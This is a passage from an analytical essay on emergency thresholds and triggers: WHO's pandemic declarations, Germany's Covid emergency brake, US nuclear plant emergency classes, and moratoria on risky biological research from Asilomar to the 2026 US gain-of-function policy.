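WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June 2009, when more than 70 countries had reported cases. A year later, Flynn's report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), accused WHO of vastly overrating the danger. Flynn argued that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic just before declaring one, and he suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over “the pandemic that never was”* quotes his report's figure of $7 billion to $10 billion for the industry's expected profits from the vaccine. The Assembly adopted much of this criticism in its own *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (PACE, 2010).

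Flynn's best evidence was WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness, which described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO deleted the phrase on 4 May 2009 without announcing the change. It later said that the words had never been part of the formal definition and had been online for some months.

Doshi points out in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* that they had in fact been there for more than six years. But he also thinks the accusation misses the point, because WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza. It had defined only the phases, and it declared a pandemic because the virus met the criteria for Phase 6.

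Those criteria had changed. Doshi writes that the virus would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the 2005 guidelines, because it was not a new subtype. The 2009 version also accepted a new mixture of genes from existing viruses. The 2005 guidelines listed severity among the factors WHO might consider when choosing between Phases 3, 4 and 5, but did not make it a condition for declaring a pandemic.

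WHO began the revision in November 2007, so it can't have made these changes to suit the swine flu virus. But it published the new guidelines on 25 April 2009, the day its Emergency Committee first met about the outbreak, so governments had to learn a new scale while the alert level was rising.

The charge of undue influence is weaker. WHO's review committee examined internal documents, interviewed staff and advisers, and found no evidence that companies had influenced the decision or tried to. WHO had set up this committee itself, so it wasn't fully independent, but Flynn had no direct evidence of influence. WHO invited suspicion by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until August 2010. *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* (Mara, 2010) reports the committee chairman's explanation that the secrecy was partly meant to stop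 companies from approaching the members. When WHO published the names, it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, which it had not considered serious enough to exclude them.

The contracts may even have slowed WHO down. In *The classical definition of a pandemic is not elusive*, Kelly says WHO declared the pandemic several weeks after the virus met the ordinary epidemiological definition, an epidemic across a very wide area. He attributes part of the delay to the link with vaccine production. That explanation is his inference, but the review committee also concluded that WHO waited until the evidence of spread was undeniable. When raising the alert level triggers expensive commitments, the people who set it have a reason to hesitate, and others have a reason to suspect them of rushing.

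Doshi and Kelly disagree about the remedy. Doshi thinks the word "pandemic" must imply severity, because otherwise there is no reason to have special pandemic plans. Kelly would define a pandemic by its spread alone and use a separate severity index to decide how much vaccine to order, if any. Kelly's approach seems better for a trigger, because it would let WHO announce that a virus had spread worldwide without committing anyone to buy vaccine.

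### Why WHO did not measure severity

Severity is hard to measure early in an outbreak. Among 899 patients hospitalised in Mexico with the new virus between late March and 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. Kelly puts the eventual death rate among everyone infected at roughly 0.01% to 0.03%, similar to seasonal influenza, although more of the dead were young.

Early figures overstate a disease's death rate because doctors notice the sickest people first. Suppose a virus infects a million people and kills 200 of them, a death rate of 0.02%. If doctors test only the 2,000 sickest, including all 200 who die, the apparent rate is 10%.

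Hospital admissions are also a flawed measure of severity, since they depend on policy as well as illness. Early in the pandemic, Mexico and some other countries admitted every case to limit the spread. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's influenza expert, said that WHO tried to take severity into account but would not delay decisions for it. The review committee accepted that measuring severity was difficult, but still wanted WHO to practise it in every ordinary influenza season. It also recommended a simpler scale, possibly with three phases.

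In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The new phases describe the global situation, and countries no longer have to match their actions to them. Each country is supposed to assess its own risk from how easily the virus spreads, how serious the illness is and how it affects health services. A country with few cases therefore doesn't have to act because of outbreaks elsewhere, but a government under pressure to do nothing also has no fixed rule requiring it to follow its plans.

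### Declaring an international emergency

WHO's main legal alert, the public health emergency of international concern, is separate from the influenza phases and can cover any disease. The Director-General can declare one under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. There is no numerical threshold. The Director-General consults an Emergency Committee but makes the decision alone. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus.

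Countries have a more mechanical rule for alerting WHO. They must notify it of any event that meets at least two of four criteria: the event is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread internationally, or it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

A declaration lets WHO issue recommendations, but WHO's review committee noted that countries face no enforceable sanctions for ignoring them. A declaration can also hurt the country that reports an outbreak. In 2009 several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, even though international organisations had assured them that pork didn't spread the virus. Advisers who expect that kind of reaction have a reason to wait for more evidence.

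The WHO Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was split over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Tedros did not declare one until 30 January, after the committee met again. WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818 in that week, though some of the increase reflected faster testing. The committee complained that it could only choose between an emergency and no emergency, and asked for an intermediate level.

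The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reporting in 2021, thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It also criticised governments for taking a wait-and-see approach in February, after the declaration. Their inaction probably lost more time than the delay of about a week in January. Many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time Tedros began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force under the regulations.

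Countries have since added a level above the existing emergency, not the intermediate one the committee wanted. The World Health Assembly approved the change in June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that hadn't rejected it. The United States had. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
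- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action.

These criteria cover the damage a disease does as well as its spread, so a mild pandemic like that of 2009 would be less likely to qualify. The words "at high risk" allow an early declaration but leave much to judgement. Vaccine supplies may again depend on the declaration. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as donations. Countries left the details to an annex that they had yet to negotiate when they adopted the agreement.

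### Germany's emergency brake

In spring 2021 Germany adopted a much more automatic rule. The Robert Koch Institute, its public health agency, published a seven-day incidence for every district:

incidence = cases reported in seven days ÷ population × 100,000

In a district of 250,000 people, 250 reported cases in a week gave an incidence of 100 per 100,000. If the published figure exceeded 100 for three days in a row, federal restrictions began on the second day after that. With some exceptions, people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A household could meet only one person from outside it, and most leisure venues closed. Most shops could serve customers only by appointment, and above 150 they could only let customers collect orders. Above 165, most school pupils could not attend in person.

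The restrictions ended on the second day after a district had spent five working days in a row below the threshold. They took longer to lift than to impose, which kept a district near the threshold from switching back and forth every few days.

The threshold of 100 came from politics more than epidemiology. In May 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's states chose an incidence of 50 as a limit because local health offices could not trace the contacts of every case much above that level. On 3 March 2021, with the public tired of a long lockdown, they agreed on a reopening plan with a brake at 100, a level at which, by the 2020 reasoning, contact tracing would already have failed. The school threshold was also a compromise, lowered from 200 in the draft law.

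The states were supposed to apply the March brake themselves, but some applied it loosely, so parliament wrote it into federal law. The law took effect on 23 April and expired on 30 June. It solved a problem that airlines still have with unstable approaches, where the criteria are clear but someone has to choose to act on them. In November 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the brake, including the school closures.

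The brake's effect on infections is uncertain. National incidence peaked at just under 170 on 26 April and fell below 100 by mid-May. But people typically appear in the figures a week or more after infection, so the timing of the peak implies that infections had begun to fall before the law took effect. Statisticians at LMU Munich reported in May that they saw no direct link between the brake and the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects.

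The brake may still have had an effect. Many districts already had similar restrictions under state rules, and people may have become more careful during the debate over the law. Vaccination and warmer weather were also reducing infections. Comparing districts just above and just below 100 could help separate these causes, but many just below 100 also had state restrictions.

### How delay and testing distort the count

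Incidence figures lag behind infections. Suppose people appear in the figures ten days after infection on average, and infections grow by 5% a day. The brake starts four days after the first reading above 100, so restrictions begin about 14 days after the infections in that reading occurred. By then, daily infections have roughly doubled (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). A lower threshold or a faster count could compensate, much as reactor engineers allow for the time that control rods take to move.

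Late reports also make the latest figure too low. If a district of 100,000 people has 110 cases in a week but 12% of the reports arrive late, its published incidence is about 97, which is too low to trigger Germany's emergency brake. The German rule used the figure as first published, even if later reports raised it. This gave everyone a fixed number to follow, but it meant a district could avoid the brake by reporting slowly.

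Holidays had a similar effect. Around Easter 2021, with laboratories and doctors' offices closed, Germany's incidence fell from about 134 to about 106 in six days, then rose to about 160 a week later. The requirement of five working days below 100 gave some protection against such dips.

The number of tests matters even more. A district with 300 infections per 100,000 people reports an incidence of 120 if tests find 40% of them, and 90 if tests find 30%. A district could escape the brake by testing a quarter less, without preventing any infections. One that tested all its schoolchildren could trigger the brake by finding cases it would otherwise have missed. The share of positive tests provides a partial check, because it tends to rise when a district tests only people who are obviously ill.

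Most such distortions happen without dishonesty. Hine found that the end of routine testing during the 2009 pandemic was one reason the UK's four nations were hard to compare. WHO's review committee described laboratory backlogs and weekly data requests that overwhelmed some countries. But a threshold also gives officials a motive to cheat. In March 2021 Italian prosecutors alleged that health officials in Sicily had falsified the figures they sent to Rome, where the government used regional data to decide which regions faced the strictest rules.

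### When a case comes to mean less

A threshold can go out of date even if everyone counts honestly. Suppose 8% of reported cases need hospital treatment before a vaccination campaign and 2% afterwards. An incidence of 100 cases per 100,000 people then leads to 8 hospital admissions per 100,000 before the campaign and 2 after it. A threshold set at 100 would have to rise to 400 to indicate the same pressure on hospitals. The US exchanges' trading-halt triggers, which were set in points, became outdated in a similar way when the Dow rose.

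Raising the case threshold after vaccination is therefore reasonable, but it looks much like raising it to avoid a stop. A government could make the change more credible by stating beforehand what the threshold is meant to protect, such as hospital capacity, and how it will recalculate the number.

Germany instead changed the measure, making hospital admissions the main guide to restrictions in September 2021. In November its leaders agreed on state-level thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 weekly admissions per 100,000 people. Admissions are closer to the harm the restrictions were meant to prevent, and they depend less on how many healthy people take tests. But they come later than positive tests, and hospitals were slow to report them. The Robert Koch Institute also dated each admission by when the patient's infection was reported, so a patient admitted ten days later was added to an earlier week's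 count. During the autumn wave the published rate was sometimes only about half the final one, so a state's true rate could be above 6 while the official figure was barely above 3.

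## Graduated emergency classes at nuclear plants

The crew at a US nuclear plant has 15 minutes to decide which of four emergency classes applies, if any, whereas Germany's Covid emergency brake took effect only after a district had spent three days above the threshold. The automatic reactor trip doesn't depend on the crew's decision. The class determines who comes to the plant, which officials the plant notifies and, in the worst case, whether people living nearby should leave.

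### The four classes

NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines the classes, here from least to most serious:

| Class | State of the plant | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Something could reduce safety, or there is a security threat | Operating staff get ready and take the first steps of the emergency plan |
| Alert | Something has substantially reduced safety, or could | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities get current information |
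| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Staff fill the response centres, monitoring teams go out, and people needed for an evacuation take up their posts |
| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Authorities begin planned measures to protect the public |

Residents have little to do at the lower levels. Matagorda County asks people near a Texas plant to do nothing in an unusual event and to prepare to act in a site area emergency (*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has four emergency classifications*). Even in a general emergency, the plant's owner and the NRC can only recommend an evacuation. State and local officials decide whether to order one (Lochbaum 2015, *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*).

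Plants had emergency plans before Three Mile Island, and NRC guidance from 1978 had introduced planning zones of 10 and 50 miles around each plant. But the crew at Three Mile Island did not declare a general emergency until almost three and a half hours into the accident, when the core was already badly damaged. Officials lost hours of preparation. The NRC published the first guidance on standard emergency classes in 1980. The lower classes let officials hear about a problem while it may still be minor.

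### From a reading to a class

Crews choose a class by checking emergency action levels, which the NRC describes as predetermined, site-specific, observable triggers. Most plants base theirs on NEI 99-01, a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, and fill in their own instruments and numbers.

Some action levels are based on the radiation dose a person could receive at a chosen point, usually the site boundary. NEI (2024) gives the thresholds as 10 millirem for an alert, 100 for a site area emergency and 1,000 for a general emergency. The general emergency threshold, equal to 1 rem, is the low end of the range at which the Environmental Protection Agency recommends action to protect the public. Plants calculate in advance which radiation monitor readings correspond to these doses, using an assumed release and weather. If staff have a dose estimate based on actual conditions, they should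 use that instead.

Other action levels describe the state of the plant. Lochbaum cites the Hatch plant in Georgia, where losing grid power to essential circuits for more than 15 minutes is an unusual event. It becomes an alert if only one backup source remains, and a site area emergency if that source fails too. A prolonged loss of all power is a general emergency. When several conditions apply at once, the most serious one determines the class, so four unusual events and one site area emergency are classed as a site area emergency.

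No list can cover everything, so the emergency director can also declare an emergency class based on their own judgement. Under the NEI template, the shift manager makes smaller decisions, such as whether an unlisted hazard is similar enough to a flood or an explosion to count.

The crew has 15 minutes to declare an emergency class, starting when it has indications of the event. According to the NRC, the plant must then notify the state and counties within 15 minutes of the declaration, and the NRC within an hour of it. Whether this is fast enough depends on how quickly the projected dose rises. Each class's dose threshold is ten times the one below it. If the dose doubles every half hour, it takes about 100 minutes to grow tenfold, and the plant passes the alert threshold more than three hours before it reaches a general emergency. If the dose doubles every five minutes, it grows tenfold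 in about 17 minutes, and the plant could reach the site area threshold before the county has heard about the alert.

### A missed alert at Oyster Creek

At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, one action level depended on the water level at the intake, where the plant drew cooling water from a canal. An instrument measured the water level as a pressure. The crew had to declare an unusual event if the reading fell below 0.94 pounds per square inch and an alert if it fell below 0.50, a difference of about a foot of water.

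Early on 6 August 2005, sea grass clogged the intake screens. According to NRC's *EA-05-199* (2006), the reading passed both thresholds between 2:35 and 3:40 a.m. and fell to zero. The crew didn't declare an unusual event until 4:03, when conditions were back to normal, and never declared an alert. The plant therefore didn't call in its emergency organisation.

According to NRC (2006), the owner's analysis found that the shift manager had misjudged whether the emergency plan applied and had not relied solely on the thresholds. Judgement is useful when no action level fits, but the shift manager used it in place of two that did. The NRC issued a white finding, meaning low to moderate safety significance. It was the plant's second in emergency preparedness within a year, so the NRC increased its oversight. The first was for the plant's slowness to correct a wrong threshold for the two highest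 emergency classes.

Oyster Creek later used the same part of its scale for the opposite problem, high water at the intake. When Superstorm Sandy caused this in 2012, the plant declared an alert that lasted almost 48 hours, according to NEI's *History of U.S. Nuclear Plants Responding to Extreme Natural Events*.

### A site area emergency on doubtful readings

The crew at LaSalle, in Illinois, acted quickly on readings they couldn't trust. Unit 1 tripped at 12:23 a.m. on 20 February 2006 while it was shutting down to refuel. The instruments didn't show 3 of the reactor's 185 control rods as fully inserted, although every other reading suggested that the chain reaction had stopped.

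The relevant action level required a site area emergency if automatic and manual scrams had failed to "establish shutdown criteria". The plant's emergency documents didn't define those criteria. A supervisor asked the nuclear engineer on duty whether the reactor would stay shut down under all conditions with the three rods stuck out, and the engineer couldn't say without detailed computer calculations. The crew declared the emergency at 12:28, and NRC inspectors later judged the declaration appropriate (NRC, 2006).

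Inspectors later found it highly probable that one rod had stopped partway and went fully in only when operators triggered a second scram, about 24 minutes after the first. Two days after the event, the plant had reported that all the rods went in immediately and only the indications were wrong, according to NRC's *Event Reports For 02/22/2006* (2006). The plant added that the reactor would have stayed shut down even with the three rods fully out.

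The all-clear was less reliable than the alarm. When operators restarted the computer that displayed rod positions, its software showed every rod as "fully inserted", regardless of its actual position. The crew relied on that display when they left the failure-to-scram procedure seven minutes after the trip. But they kept the site area emergency in force until 4:27 a.m., so the emergency staff stayed on duty despite the false display.

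The failure-to-scram procedure required operators to block automatic emergency cooling, because cold water can restart the reaction if rods are out. But blocking the cooling carried its own risk. In *LaSalle's Deliberate Walk Down the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl Pathways* (2006), a letter to the NRC, Lochbaum argued that leaving the core without this cooling for seven minutes was far more dangerous than three doubtful rods. His comparison with Chernobyl is weak, since the blocked cooling there didn't affect the accident. His main point is stronger, because a leak was also possible that night and the reactor had just tripped because five valves opened unexpectedly. The inspectors' timeline shows that operators blocked the cooling a second time at 12:45.

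### How often plants declare an emergency

US plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, according to Lochbaum. In January 2015, Lochbaum wrote that the most recent site area emergency was still the one at LaSalle. No plant has declared a general emergency since the NRC set the criteria after Three Mile Island, according to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*.

By 2020 the total had fallen to nine unusual events, two of them at sites other than power plants. There were no alerts for the second year in a row. These figures come from a consultancy report, Operations Support Services' *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021).

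Plants withdrew two of the nine declarations. Watts Bar, in Tennessee, had declared an unusual event for a fire, but the smoke came from an overheated transformer and there was no flame. Monticello, in Minnesota, had declared one because a helicopter hovered over the site for about ten minutes. The helicopter was inspecting power lines for another utility. Monticello's reactor stayed at full power, so the false alarm was far less disruptive than a spurious trip would have been.

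Operations Support Services attributes the fall in declarations to the sixth revision of NEI 99-01, which plants adopted gradually after 2012 and which requires fewer declarations, so the fall doesn't show that plants became safer. The consultancy thinks the 2020 total would have been three if every power plant had used that revision, excluding the two withdrawn declarations. A single event can also sharply raise the annual count. An East Coast earthquake led plants to declare 16 unusual events and an alert on one day in August 2011.

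### Disputes at the boundaries

The industry has kept moving the boundaries between the classes. In the seventh revision of its guidance, NEI stopped classing a radioactive release at more than twice the permitted limits for an hour as an unusual event. It also moved high radiation that blocks access to equipment from alert to unusual event, because an alert would call in the whole emergency organisation. Under the revision, staff at a shut-down reactor must consider an alert after 30 minutes without being able to monitor the water level, instead of 15.

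NEI represents the companies that pay for these responses, so its view that the risks are too small to justify a declaration deserves some suspicion. But some of the changes are clearly sensible. One deleted action level depended on liquid samples that staff might have to collect outdoors and send to a laboratory. That could take hours, and the crew has 15 minutes to decide whether to declare an emergency.

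Companies and regulators can also disagree about when the time limit for declaring an emergency starts. The owner of Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, started it when operators had failed to stop a leak or expected to fail. According to NRC (2015), it should start when instruments first show that the leak has passed an action level. If operators spent 20 minutes trying to close a valve, the owner's interpretation would allow 50 minutes before the county heard about the leak, instead of 30. Inspectors found the problem while reviewing drills, before it could delay a real declaration, and the NRC issued a white finding.

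Adding thresholds also gives staff more numbers to get wrong. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* records that Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, received a white finding in 2014 because staff had miscalculated the threshold radiation readings for all three upper emergency classes after replacing one unit's monitors.

### Graduated levels or a single stop

The main argument for several levels is that some responses cause much larger losses than others when they prove unnecessary. Suppose staffing the response centres needlessly causes a loss of 1 unit, and failing to staff them in a real accident causes a loss of 1,000. By the formula for the best threshold, staffing them is worthwhile once the chance of an accident passes about 0.1%. If a needless evacuation causes a loss of 1,000 units and a missed one causes a loss of 100,000, evacuation is worthwhile above about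 1%. If one level triggered both responses, officials would have to set it near 1%, and nobody would prepare when the risk was 0.5%.

That is why the threshold for a single stop tends to be set too high to be useful early. WHO's Emergency Committee asked for an intermediate alert level in January 2020 for a similar reason.

Real emergencies are too rare to provide the practice that levels are also supposed to give. Seven declarations a year among 90-odd reactors is roughly one per reactor every 13 years. Crews get more practice from the full-scale exercises that each plant holds at least every two years. Lochbaum points out that the public does not take part in these exercises and would have to respond correctly without having rehearsed.

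With several levels to choose from, people might settle on a middle one to avoid the top. The rule that the most serious condition determines the class guards against this, and crews don't have to go through the classes in order. LaSalle's crew went straight to the third class. Oyster Creek's crew came closest to choosing too low a level to avoid a higher one when they eventually declared the lowest class, although the readings had required an alert. Every US plant uses the same four classes, so we can't compare them with a group of plants that has a single level.

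A single automatic stop suits a danger that can grow within seconds, when one action with fairly minor downsides almost always makes the plant safer. Graduated levels suit a danger that develops over hours, especially if the responses take time to prepare and can do harm themselves, as an evacuation can. Reactors face both kinds of danger, because the chain reaction can run away too fast for people to discuss a response, and decay heat remains after the trip and may take hours to damage the core if cooling fails.

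High winds cut off grid power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. The reactor tripped automatically from 82% power, and the plant declared an unusual event while two diesel generators supplied electricity. Under action levels like Hatch's, losing one generator would have raised the class to an alert, and losing both would have raised it to a site area emergency.

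## Moratoria on hazardous biological research

A nuclear plant's crew can read an emergency class off its instruments, but biologists have no instrument that measures how dangerous an experiment is before they do it. Each of the four best-known halts to biological research was a moratorium, a temporary stop to a class of research by agreement or by order. All four began when people became worried rather than when a measurement crossed a threshold.

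| Halt | What set it off | What it covered | Who could enforce it | Who kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Scientists' worries about planned experiments | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | Nobody | Biologists doing other recombinant DNA work |
| 2012–13 | Two laboratories made bird flu spread between ferrets | Making H5N1 flu more transmissible in mammals | Nobody | Laboratories testing natural strains or altering other viruses |
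| 2014–17 | Accidents at federal laboratories, and a long dispute | US funding for enhancing influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Funding agencies | Exempted projects, and private laboratories that chose to |
| 2025 onwards | A presidential order | US funding for seven kinds of result in any pathogen | Funding agencies | Privately funded laboratories |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

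In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they lacked in nature. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were judging a potential risk with little experimental data.

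The signatories had no power to enforce the deferral, yet nobody is known to have broken it. It had some advantages that later halts lacked. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, the signatories included leaders of the field, and they had promised a meeting to decide what to do next.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. They ranked the risks by discussion, without accident figures. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the result into guidelines in 1976.

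The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and even there researchers broke them. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid (a ring of bacterial DNA) that NIH had not yet certified as safe. They destroyed the clones and started again with an approved plasmid.

The feared hazards never appeared, so the 1974 letter may have been a false alarm. If so, it did little harm, because it delayed only a small part of a new field by months.

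### What gain-of-function research is

The U.S. government (2014) explained in a set of questions and answers that "gain of function," in the broad sense, covers any change that gives a biological agent a new or stronger ability. A bacterium altered to make insulin would qualify. The dispute is over a much narrower category of work, which makes a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts.

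Researchers can adapt a virus to a new host by changing chosen genes. They can also infect one animal, use the virus that grew in it to infect a second, and repeat. Variants that grow well in the new host outgrow the others, so researchers don't need to know beforehand which mutations will help.

Gain-of-function research usually has a defensive purpose. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026) lists the aims of predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and preparing for outbreaks. If scientists know which mutations let a bird virus spread between mammals, they can look for those mutations in birds.

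### The 2012 halt on bird flu experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Late that year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. A US advisory board asked the teams to leave the details out of their papers.

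In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on further experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They said they would continue testing H5N1 strains found in nature. The pause ended up lasting a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* (2014).

The halt depended entirely on the signatories keeping their word. When they ended it in January 2013, researchers elsewhere could resume work, but those in the United States or with US funding had to keep waiting because the US government had not yet set its terms.

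The halt also came late, when the viruses already existed, so unlike a reactor trip it could prevent only later experiments. Both teams published their results in full during 2012, after the advisory board changed its mind.

### The 2014 funding pause

Three accidents at US government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to laboratories with weaker protection, which put dozens of workers at risk. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to a poultry laboratory, and senior officials learned of the contamination only weeks after it was discovered. A scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus.

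McNeil (2014) attributes the pause that the White House announced on 17 October to these accidents and the controversy over dangerous research. The accidents were good evidence that careful laboratories make mistakes, but none of them happened in a gain-of-function experiment. A rule based on them would have dealt with how staff kill, label and store samples instead.

The US government stopped new funding for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more able to spread among mammals by respiratory droplets, according to HHS, the US health department. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Newsday reported that the government only asked researchers who were already doing such work, or who had private funding, to pause voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which it did in December 2017.

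The pause's wording covered work that few people feared. NIH's director later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects at first and that ten of them had since received exceptions, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to make mice ill in order to test drugs and vaccines on them. The wording applied because the adapted virus would cause worse disease in a mammal, though it was not obviously more dangerous to people.

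Agency heads could grant exceptions for urgently needed work, so the ten exempted projects were not necessarily harmless. The rate of false alarms may therefore have been lower than ten out of 21.

Official descriptions of the pause also differed on whether it applied to expected or intended enhancement of a virus. Newsday quotes an exemption for tests of natural viruses unless there was a "reasonable expectation" that the tests would enhance them. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes a moratorium on projects whose intent was enhancement. A researcher who combines two viruses out of curiosity has no such intent, but may have good reason to expect a stronger virus.

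### One attempt at a number

A case of this kind reached NIH in 2016. The EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, was using an NIH grant to fund work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. EcoHealth's partners had built hybrids from bat coronaviruses related to SARS, and proposed to build more, including some based on MERS. Staff who managed the grant referred the plans to an NIH committee that judged whether studies fell under the pause, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that opposes such research. NIH let the work continue because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous than their parent viruses.

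NIH added the condition that if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times (1 log) better than the parent virus, EcoHealth had to stop experiments with it and tell the agency.

In later tests on mice with a human receptor, some hybrids reached levels well over ten times the parent's in the first days, and one made the mice sicker. NIH said in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had sent the data in a progress report in April 2018. It also argued that the figures counted copies of viral genes, not live virus, and that the gap had closed by the end of the experiment. The government cut off EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and later barred it for five years.

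EcoHealth clearly stood to benefit from its reading of the condition, and a cautious laboratory would have called NIH. But "grew" was badly underspecified, because the condition included no host, counting method or day for the count.

Random error would have caused trouble even with a better definition. If each measurement of growth has a standard deviation of half a log, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.7 log. A hybrid that grows exactly as well as its parent will then appear to exceed the 1-log limit about 8% of the time, and one that grows 30 times as well will appear to stay within it about a quarter of the time. Averaging three measurements of each virus reduces the false alarm rate to below 1%.

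No one can measure an engineered virus's properties until someone has made it, so rules meant to prevent its creation must rely on a forecast. This is why official texts use words like "anticipated" and "expectation".

The measurements are also indirect. Laboratories cannot test spread between people, so they use ferrets, and usually only a few. If a virus infects half of the ferrets exposed to it, an experiment that exposes four will show no spread one time in 16.

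### The 2025 order

No accident triggered the fourth halt, which President Trump ordered on 5 May 2025. His executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), blames the previous administration for weak oversight and cites Covid-19, whose origin is still in dispute. A stricter policy from that administration was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had already prepared for it.

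The 2014 pause applied to three groups of viruses. The new order covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of seven results. These results include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, making it resistant to useful drugs, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent.

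NIH acted on the order in June. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) ended support for such work in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended support for the rest. NIH accepted no requests for exceptions and gave grant holders 12 days to identify any projects it had missed.

More than 40 awards lost their funding, and Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. NIH had flagged 12 of those under the drug-resistance heading. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so a leak is unlikely to start a sudden pandemic.

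The group cites a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. NIH's account, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, differs mainly on who was at fault. According to NIH, staff identified projects that might meet the definition, then "inappropriately" decided which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list.

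Stopping every doubtful project is reasonable if someone soon decides which ones can resume. The order gave the government 120 days to produce a new policy, but it took 441.

### The policy of July 2026

That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for the seven results. It broadens some of them, for example to include harm to plants and animals. The ban also covers research with a "substantial risk" of such a result, intended or not, and the creation of mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

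Research with the potential for a banned result can get funding if an independent board first reviews it to ensure that it stays short of the ban. "Potential" means that experts would expect the result with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results they consider possible but highly unlikely. Two competent virologists could disagree about whether a 2% chance is non-trivial. The government chose to stop listing particular pathogens and judge risks instead. The wording can therefore cover a pathogen that nobody had thought to list, but scientists can't look up whether it covers theirs.

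Researchers do much of the judging themselves. They must declare in writing whether a proposal could fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. If ongoing work may meet the definition of banned research, they must halt it at once and report it within 24 hours. They may lose the project by doing so, but they may lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise the danger.

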